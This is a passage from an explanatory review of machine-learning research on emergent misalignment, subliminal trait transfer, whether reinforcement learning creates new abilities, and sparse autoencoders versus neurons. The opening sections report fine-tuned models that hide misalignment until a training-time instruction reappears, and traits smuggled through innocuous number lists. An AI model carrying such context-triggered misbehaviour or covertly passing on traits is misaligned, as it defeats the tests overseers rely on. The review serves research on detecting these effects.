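Inoculation can also leave misalignment that the standard questions miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler dataset with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, the model then rarely claimed to be Hitler when tested with no instruction, whereas it did so 31% of the time after training without inoculation. But when they repeated the instruction at test time, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", sometimes led the model to claim to be Hitler. The model seems to have associated the behaviour with the wording of the instruction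 as well as its meaning.

These results do not apply directly to Anthropic's training, because MacDiarmid's model learned from answers and reasoning that it produced itself, whereas most of Dubiński's models imitated supplied text. In a separate experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to give false answers. When it was tested with the same instruction, 11.6% of its responses to the standard questions were misaligned if it had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. When the instruction was only similar, the misalignment disappeared. Inoculation may therefore work better in reinforcement learning than in ordinary fine-tuning, but testing only without the training prompt would still be risky.

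### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In the experiments on insecure code and bird names, a person could at least read the examples and guess what they suggest about the writer. In *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and others described in July 2025, the examples seem to contain nothing relevant. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

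1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded any answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000.
3. They fine-tuned a "student" on these lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They asked the student questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" In many cases, it now named cats more often than before.

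Cloud and others found that this generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. They also proved a mathematical result that helps explain why the starting model matters. Suppose both models start from parameters θ₀, and a small change d gives the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the original output by about Jd, where J contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student takes a small gradient step towards the teacher's output, its parameters change by

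Δθ = η Jᵀ J d

The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is d · Δθ = η|Jd|², which cannot be negative. So the student never moves against the teacher's change, even if the input is unrelated to the trait. If the teacher got its trait from a small gradient step on some loss, then in this approximation a small enough imitation step will not increase that loss.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, both starting at 0. Its output on number tasks is w₁ + w₂, and its preference for cats is w₁. Raising w₁ to 0.1 gives a teacher whose output on number tasks and preference for cats are both 0.1. A student that starts from the same parameters and is trained to match this output moves both parameters equally, to 0.05, and so acquires half of the teacher's preference for cats. If the preference for cats were w₁ − w₂ instead, the same training would leave the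 student's preference at 0.

The proof covers one small training step, in which the student is trained on the teacher's full output. In the animal experiments, the student takes many steps and is trained only on numbers sampled from the teacher. The teacher's preference also comes from an instruction rather than a change to its parameters. The proof therefore makes transfer less surprising but does not predict how much will occur in a real experiment.

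Nief and colleagues found that this transfer of preferences depends heavily on the training method and the model. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves memory and computation by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction's *rank* is the number of independent directions it can use. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1.

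The effect also depended on the prompt. Before training, 8.9% of Qwen's answers mentioned wolves. After rank-32 training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, this rose to 50.4% when the test used the same opening instruction as the training ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud…"), but only to 12.9% when the test had no opening instruction.

Their title slightly overstates this evidence. Cloud's team found strong and consistent transfer in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether LoRA is responsible there. Still, the failures in open models show that a shared starting point is not sufficient for transfer. A student can learn to imitate the numbers with or without acquiring the preference, and Nief and colleagues say they do not know why this varies between runs.

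### Attempts to predict the outcome

Emergent misalignment is hard to predict partly because its frequency varies so much between experiments. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more affected. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the problem and kept over 90% of the performance on the intended task. Betley and colleagues had concluded from experiments on a Qwen model that early stopping would not be a simple remedy.

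Small differences in the data can mislead researchers too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers had different lengths. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on half bad advice and half ordinary chat. Only one became noticeably misaligned, but the other five may not have been as safe as they looked. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% insecure code, under 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when they asked for answers formatted as a Python string.

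Li and colleagues made the most direct attempt at prediction. Before fine-tuning each model, they ran it on the prompts in the fine-tuning dataset and averaged the activations. They then measured how far the activations for each of 822 test questions were from this average. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, which included newer models such as Qwen3.5 and Olmo 3.1, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

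This is real progress, although the correlation is partly a product of how the researchers calculated it. They averaged scores over up to 20 questions at a time, which removes much of the noise, and reported the best-performing layer, though many other layers also worked. The method was much less reliable for small changes to a question. Adding random tokens to the end of a prompt could change how harmful the answers were, but the distance measure hardly predicted these changes. A more detailed measure did better, but building it required test results from the fine-tuned model.

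Li and colleagues take their results as evidence against the persona explanation, because a generally evil character should not become less evil as questions get further from the training data. When they instructed ordinary models to be evil, they found no consistent relation between evil behaviour and that distance. Their case is weaker for Olmo 3.1, where the correlation was about −0.65 for both the fine-tuned and the instructed versions. The results are also compatible with a character that appears only in certain contexts, as in Dubiński's experiments, but that explanation predicts little unless it specifies the contexts.

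A prompt's distance from the training prompts may indicate where misalignment will be worst, but it cannot indicate whether a dataset will cause misalignment at all. Of Betley's secure and insecure datasets, only the insecure one makes models broadly misaligned. The two contain the same requests and differ only in the answers, so distances measured from the requests alone are the same for both.

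## Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or brings out existing ones

In the persona explanation of emergent misalignment, fine-tuning brings out a character the model learned in pretraining. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning similarly brings out abilities the model already had. A model that solves more problems after reinforcement learning may have learned something new, or it may just be more likely to use a method it already had.

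### Rewarding the better answers

The dispute is mostly about tasks where a program can check the answer. Researchers call training on such tasks *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. A common algorithm for it, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 8 or 16.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
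3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*, A.
4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.

Leaving out some refinements, the update for a group of G answers is

θ(new) = θ + η × (1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇ ln p(answer i | question; θ)

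The sign is plus because the update raises a reward instead of lowering a loss. Suppose two of eight answers to a question are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model solves a question on 1% of its attempts, all eight answers will be wrong 92% of the time.

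### One attempt or a hundred

Researchers test what a model could already do before reinforcement learning by letting it try each problem many times. They measure *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model (one without reinforcement learning) solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it always solves seven of them and never solves the other three.

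| Attempts per problem, k | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 70% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer. But the curves cross at about 24 attempts, because the base model occasionally solves three problems that the trained model no longer can. A crossing therefore suggests that training has concentrated the model's attempts on fewer solutions and left it unable to solve some problems it could solve before.

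The measure can also count lucky guesses as successes. If a model can't solve a problem but guesses the right number 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. This is less of a problem for code, since a random program will hardly ever pass a full set of tests.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The base models included Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. In mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter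 base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

The team checked for lucky guesses by reading the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, there were 25 problems that it solved in less than 5% of attempts at each, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The harder AIME competition had only seven such problems. One was too ambiguous to judge, and five of the other six had valid reasoning. So luck does not explain most of the cases they read, though the AIME sample is tiny.

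The base model also gave the trained model's solutions about the same probability per token as its own more typical answers, though this is limited evidence because it comes from only two problems. In another experiment, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

It isn't certain why trained models stop solving some problems that their base models could solve. One possible cause is that a rarely solved problem seldom produces a rewarded answer, so updates made for easier problems can make its solution less likely. Another is that trained models vary their answers less. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's sampling more random, to match the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

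*Distillation*, or fine-tuning on answers written by a stronger model, had a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. The base model's pass@k may therefore limit what the network learns from its own attempts, but it does not limit what a network of that size can learn.

### Problems the base model could not solve

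Crossing curves are expected on problems that the base model can already solve, since there is little room to improve at high k. Harder problems are a better test. ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning by Liu and others, reported gains on tasks where the base model did badly, particularly puzzles made of letters arranged in two dimensions. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites this study but points out that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to tell how a model found a new strategy.

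The researchers used a narrower task based on *Manufactoria*, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They invented a programming language for it, so no model could have seen solutions in that language during pretraining. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters made 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems from one family. None of the 12,800 attempts produced a complete solution, so the model's average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000.

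Ordinary GRPO failed because the model had almost no successes to learn from. The team then based the reward on the share of tests each program passed. This helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 updates, with almost no program passing every test. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 updates, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

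The researchers call this grokking, although it differs from grokking in modular addition, where the network fits its training examples long before it generalises. Here the model did badly even on the training problems until the jump. The result is strong evidence against the claim that a base model's pass@128 sets a ceiling on what reinforcement learning can achieve. However, it depended on a reward for partial success, which is not available for most mathematics problems.

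### Combining known skills

A model might also acquire an ability by combining things it can already do. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with invented functions that change strings of letters. They first taught a model the individual functions by next-token prediction. Reinforcement learning on single functions improved the model's use of them but did not teach it to apply one function to the output of another. The model learned to do this through reinforcement learning on simple combinations, and the skill carried over to more complex ones. It also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations.

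Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies found no new skills because they tested models on problems the base model could already solve in a reasonable number of attempts. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. Despite the apparent disagreement, this failure matches what happened when Yuan's team trained on single functions, because OMEGA's training set contained no problems that combined the skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks, though training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

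A model may learn to solve longer problems without learning to combine skills in new ways. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied these two abilities separately using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. They sorted the solutions by structure. For example, (a + b) × (c + d) splits the calculation into two equal parts, while a − (b ÷ (c + d)) nests each step inside another. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on and produce structures they had not seen in training. The models mastered balanced structures, like the first example, before others and remained unreliable on structures like the second, where most of the calculation is nested on the right.

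*Composition-RL* (2026) tried something similar with ordinary mathematics problems and models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. It chained problems together so that the answer to one became part of the next. Training on chains of two raised the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three to 78.4%, compared with 58.5% after training on unchained problems. The choice of training problems made a large difference, but these are average scores per attempt, so they don't show that the base model would have failed given hundreds of attempts.

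### Controlling what the model knew beforehand

Nobody knows exactly which methods a model trained on web text has seen. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, avoided this problem by giving a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model arithmetic problems in which code names replaced the numbers 0 to 10, in a different order for each problem. In some problems the model had to find the result of several operations on a starting number, and in others it had to find the starting number from the result. The researchers fine-tuned the model to work forwards through the operations, to work backwards, or to choose between the two at random. They then applied reinforcement learning on longer problems.

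| Methods in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy after fine-tuning (2–5 operations) | Accuracy after reinforcement learning (6–9 operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backwards only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Both | about 80% | at least 95% |

The three models looked equally good before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the model that knew both methods had learned which one suited each type of question, while neither of the other two had discovered the method it lacked. Krishnamurthy and colleagues observed no new methods, although the models got better at carrying out the ones they had. The runs lasted at most 1,000 updates, so longer training might have produced a different result. The experiment shows that large gains can come from choosing well among known methods, and that a single-attempt score before training may not predict which models will gain.

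Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the pretraining as well. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, so that lucky guesses would not count.

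On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved the score on one attempt but never pass@128, as Yue's team had found with larger models. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which it had almost never solved. The gains disappeared when the training problems were much too hard. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only at the "edge of competence", where it fails on most attempts but not all.

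They also varied how often a particular kind of story, such as one about teachers and schools rather than zoo animals, appeared in pretraining. When the simplest problems with that kind of story made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning could not teach the model to solve harder ones. When they made up 1%, the model could learn to solve even problems with 20 operations. A small change in the pretraining data can therefore determine whether reinforcement learning succeeds, which makes it harder to credit the resulting ability to either stage alone.

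### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities, the reward might not need to contain much information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with increasingly useless rewards in place of the correct ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

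| Which answers earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that matched the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers that matched a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Answers picked at random | 21.4 |
| Answers with a result in the required format | 13.8 |

The useless rewards nearly always failed on Llama and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to the Qwen model's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning. It did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with useless rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more.

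Much of the gain did not require training. When researchers made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%. This is good evidence that the useless rewards brought out an existing habit that only some models have.

Random rewards favour every answer equally on average, so it is still odd that they push a model in any direction. The team attributes this to *clipping*, a limit on how far an update can move a token's probability from its value when the model wrote the answer. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12. A token at 0.9 would hit the limit at 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops it from rising, but does stop it from falling below 0.72. Random updates therefore tend to make likely tokens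 more likely. In runs without clipping, random rewards had no consistent effect, and scores rose or fell by chance.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame leaked test problems instead. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Qwen also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. It could not reproduce the rest of any problem published later. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse.

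Wu and colleagues also found that the official chat format substantially lowered the untrained model's score on MATH-500. Much of the apparent gain from training came from reversing that drop.

The evidence for leakage is hard to dispute, but leakage may not be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues report that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not do by reciting stored answers. Long arithmetic expressions also differ from competition problems, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, useless rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. This fits leakage, but also a habit that helps less on harder problems.

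*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that useless rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, describes other work in which clipping had too small an effect to matter and some non-Qwen models also improved. It leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Shao and colleagues say in the February 2026 revision of their abstract that gains from random rewards need not reflect real improvements in ability.

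Random rewards may still be useful for testing what a model learned in pretraining. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied them to successive checkpoints. Early checkpoints hardly improved with any reward, later ones improved only with correct rewards, and some runs from midtraining checkpoints reached high accuracy even with random rewards. The same reinforcement learning can therefore appear to teach a model a lot or nothing, depending on which checkpoint it starts from.

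### What counts as a new ability

Language models give every token a nonzero probability, so a base model can in principle already produce any text. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would produce a correct solution with enough attempts. A claim that an ability is new is therefore meaningful only if it specifies a number of attempts within which the base model fails.

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each step right half the time. If errors are independent, it solves the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves it 36% of the time. The model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do, but it now often solves problems that the base model would almost never solve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities in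 this way, but someone who thinks it only sharpens existing abilities could accept the same calculation.

With a definition like this, the two sides agree on much. On problems that the base model already solves fairly often, reinforcement learning mainly makes right answers more frequent. Sun and colleagues say this too, though they argue that it produces new strategies in harder cases. The base model also needs the component skills, and some of its attempts must earn a reward. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Foster and others that, in many settings, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already assigns enough probability to the desired answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a consensus that the outcome depends on how close the task is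 to the limit of what the base model can do.

Researchers still disagree about how far a model can get by repeatedly extending the limit of what it can solve, and whether it can find a method that isn't a combination of known ones. Sun's models remained weak on problems that needed a qualitatively different approach, and those in OMEGA still scored near zero on most such problems. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), models received guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond their limit before reinforcement learning. The guidance raised their scores at 256 attempts, but some of the new reasoning came from the teacher.

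A developer could use a base model's pass@k to forecast which abilities reinforcement learning will make reliable. The forecast would often be useful on familiar kinds of problems, but it would have missed the Manufactoria result.

### From small open models to frontier systems

The largest models in these experiments had about 30 billion parameters, and many of the training runs lasted only a few hundred updates. Shao and colleagues suggest only that reinforcement learning teaches no new reasoning at the amounts of compute open-source projects use. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more compute would let trained models overtake their base models at high k.

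There is good reason to expect more from longer training. In Zhang's experiment, training on problems of 11 to 14 operations let the model solve longer ones, which could then be used for the next round of training. A developer who keeps adding harder problems might raise the limit many times, while a short run on a fixed set raises it at most once. A large model also has more skills from pretraining that it could combine. But extra training on the same problems could just as well narrow a model further, as it did in a run by Yue's team in which pass@256 fell as training went on.

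The small experiments are therefore better evidence of how reinforcement learning works than of its limits. A system that trains on its own attempts needs some of them to succeed, whatever its size. But a 7-billion-parameter model's failure to find new methods in 300 updates does not show that a frontier model will fail too.

Frontier models' abilities don't settle the dispute either. When a commercial model solves a problem that earlier models could not, the ability might come from better pretraining, from fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, or from reinforcement learning. To separate these causes, researchers would have to sample the model hundreds of times per problem just before and just after reinforcement learning, using problems they knew were absent from its earlier training. Outsiders can do this with Olmo 3 but not with the leading commercial models.

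## What the internal features of a trained model are

Sampling a model before and after reinforcement learning can show which problems it has become able to solve, but not what changed inside it. To find that out, researchers need to divide the model into parts they can identify and compare. Its *neurons* are the obvious parts, but for several years most researchers in the field considered neurons uninterpretable. They instead trained a second network to extract *features*, which are properties of the input that the model represents internally. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped establish the view that neurons are uninterpretable argued that it was mistaken.

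### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A transformer's neurons are the units of its feed-forward layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a token's list and passes it through a nonlinear function to get its activation. It then multiplies a fixed vector by this activation and adds the result to the list. The simplest way to interpret a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for something they share.

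The inputs that activated a single neuron often seemed to have nothing in common. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others described a neuron in Google's image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

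### Five features in two neurons

In 2022, Nelson Elhage and others at Anthropic proposed that polysemantic neurons result from *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and restore it. Networks with five features and two numbers could arrange the features as a pentagon, provided each feature was rarely present.

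Suppose features A to E point in directions 72° apart in a plane, with A at 0°, and the activations of two neurons give a point's horizontal and vertical position. To read a feature, the network computes how far the point lies along that feature's direction. If only A is present, with strength 1, the reading is 1 for A, cos 72° (about 0.31) for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only A's reading above zero.

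The horizontal neuron, however, activates at 1 for A and at 0.31 for both B and E. Someone who studied only this neuron would see it respond to three unrelated features, even though each feature has its own direction.

The arrangement fails when certain features occur together. If A and C are both present, their readings are each 0.19, while the reading for B, which lies between them, is 0.62. After the subtraction, the network wrongly outputs B instead of A and C. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of inputs, only 2% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each occurs in half of all inputs, the figure is 84%. Elhage's networks accordingly used superposition when features were rare, but represented only two features, at right angles, when features were common.

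Larger networks can hold many more overlapping features with little interference, because two random directions in a space with 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.03 in absolute value.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features overlap in this way, researchers need a method for recovering their directions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that they train on a model's recorded activations. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list f, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from f:

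f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is a direction, and together the columns form a dictionary. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which favours using few dictionary entries at a time, and λ sets its strength. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries.

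The pentagon shows why the penalty helps. A's own direction at strength 1 rebuilds the point for A perfectly and adds 1 to the sum. B and E at strength 1.62 each also rebuild it perfectly, but they add 3.24, so the first option has the smaller penalty.

When Anthropic applied this method to its one-layer model, the median feature scored 12 out of 14 for interpretability. Some features also control behaviour, such as the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o.

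But the penalty can also produce entries that don't correspond to parts of the model. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as two directions at right angles, and every text about dogs activates both at strength 1. Using two entries for such a text adds 2 to the sum, while using one entry that points between them adds only 1.41. The autoencoder can therefore reduce the penalty by learning a "dog" entry that includes "animal" and an "animal" entry that is inactive for dogs. David Chanin and others found such errors in real language models in 2024 and named them *feature absorption*.

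### Why the dictionary may not be the model's own

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries, though the dictionaries should match if the method finds a model's true parts. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on activations from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the roughly 131,000 entries in each dictionary were shared across seeds. Autoencoders with the penalty shown above were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of entries active. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

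The unshared entries could be real features if each dictionary captures a different part of a larger set. Even then, a feature's absence from a dictionary would be weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Thomas Heap and others (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random parameters, which had learned nothing. On the usual automated measures, the resulting features scored about as high for interpretability as those from trained models. A random network still gives different words different activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a particular word without training having put it there. Heap's team say that some features in trained models clearly come from learned computation, but that average scores often don't show whether an autoencoder has found them.

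Autoencoders also leave part of the activations unexplained. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replace a model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Even a small rise in loss can correspond to a large cut in compute. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, cutting the compute of a model like Chinchilla to a tenth raises its loss by only about 0.08, or 4%.

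Leo Gao, who had worked on OpenAI's autoencoders, largely agreed that researchers should judge the damage in terms of compute. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that converting the damage to compute is difficult in practice, but guessed that autoencoders could be useful despite their errors.

In March 2025, Nanda's own team reported disappointing results on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples, did better than classifiers built from autoencoder features, notably on kinds of requests absent from the training examples. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Later that year, Kenny Peng and others defended the method, arguing that it is better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. This is a fair reply, because nobody can train a probe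 for a concept they haven't thought of, but it supports autoencoders only as a source of hypotheses. Whether the model computes with their features remains an open question.

### Is a feature a single direction?

Researchers do not agree on what a feature is. Elhage and others considered defining it as a property that a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron to. This definition does not require humans to understand the property, but examining an existing model cannot show whether a property meets it. Most researchers use a simpler definition, in which a feature is a direction in the space of activations.

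Some concepts take more than one direction to represent. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, a podcast episode with Lee Sharkey of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes networks that represent the days of the week as directions within one plane. A rotation takes each day to the next, much as the network in the grokking experiments added numbers by representing them as angles. A dictionary could have an accurate entry for each day and still omit the arrangement that makes this calculation possible. In *Thinking in Silico*, another episode of the podcast, Goodfire's Dan Balsam describes a "rabbit" feature in vision models that takes up a few dimensions, with ears in one place and faces in another.

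This may explain some of the differences between dictionaries. Many sets of directions can approximate a circle about equally well, so two autoencoders may divide the same circle in different places. Their entries would then not match, even if both had captured the same structure.

### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

In his essay of 15 October 2026, Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argues that researchers should go back to studying neurons. He co-wrote the 2020 work on InceptionV1 and started OpenAI's 2023 project to interpret neurons automatically. He now thinks the best-known examples of superposition were misread.

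He now interprets the cat and car neuron as detecting a V shape, such as the pointed face of a cat or the front of a car. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that round shapes push its activation the other way. These extra cases matter because almost any two objects have something in common, so a description is convincing only if it also fits new pictures. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

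In another famous example, a circuit seemed to spread a car feature across a group of dog neurons. The researchers thought this stored the car feature for later layers to recover. Cammarata says that nothing later in the network uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right form. If he is right, the example lacks an essential part of superposition, since packing features together only helps if the network can separate them again.

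He proposes *recursive generalisation* instead of superposition. In this account, a neuron starts by responding to one concept and comes to respond to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In the finished model, these inputs might look like an arbitrary mixture. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes another case in his newsletter, thezvi, in which a neuron responded to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The decoded addresses and translated text also contained "pr" words.

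Under the superposition explanation, training puts unrelated properties in the same neuron because they seldom interfere, whereas under the branching explanation it puts similar properties together. If branching is right, the properties a neuron represents therefore show what the network treats as alike.

### The audits behind the essay

Cammarata supports his argument with audits of three models.

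| Model | Earlier result | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1, last layer | almost no interpretable neurons | 99–100% easily interpretable, after changes to the architecture |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.7% of neurons interpretable | about 70% of 500 sampled neurons have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | none | about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

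The InceptionV1 result concerns a new network with the original's size and training data but an architecture that Cammarata changed to help deep layers learn. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This is good evidence that the original's unreadable last layer was not an inevitable result of having too few neurons, though it doesn't make that layer readable. Cammarata says that when he retrained the original architecture and followed its least legible neurons, they grew into neighbouring concepts. This would support branching if it holds for more than the neurons he followed.

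Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* presents the 1.7% from 2023 alongside the 70% from 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable because the audits measured different things, even though both examined GPT-2 XL.

In the 2023 project, GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote an explanation. A model then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. The 1.7% of neurons scored above 0.7, which means the predictions accounted for about half of the variation in a neuron's activation. In 2026, the question was whether a neuron has one main meaning, which can be answered without predicting its activation on each token. The "pr" neuron, for example, has a single meaning, but an explanation that mentioned only words beginning with "pr" would have predicted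 low activations on the encoded addresses, which would have lowered its score.

Cammarata also had far better AI tools in 2026. Some of the increase must come from these tools and some from the different standard, but the percentages don't show how much comes from each. Scoring the new explanations by the 2023 method would separate the two effects. Sampling error is a much smaller problem, at about 4 percentage points either way with 500 neurons. As Mowshowitz points out, the jump from 1.7% to 90% that some readers celebrated isn't a direct comparison either, and those two figures also come from different models.

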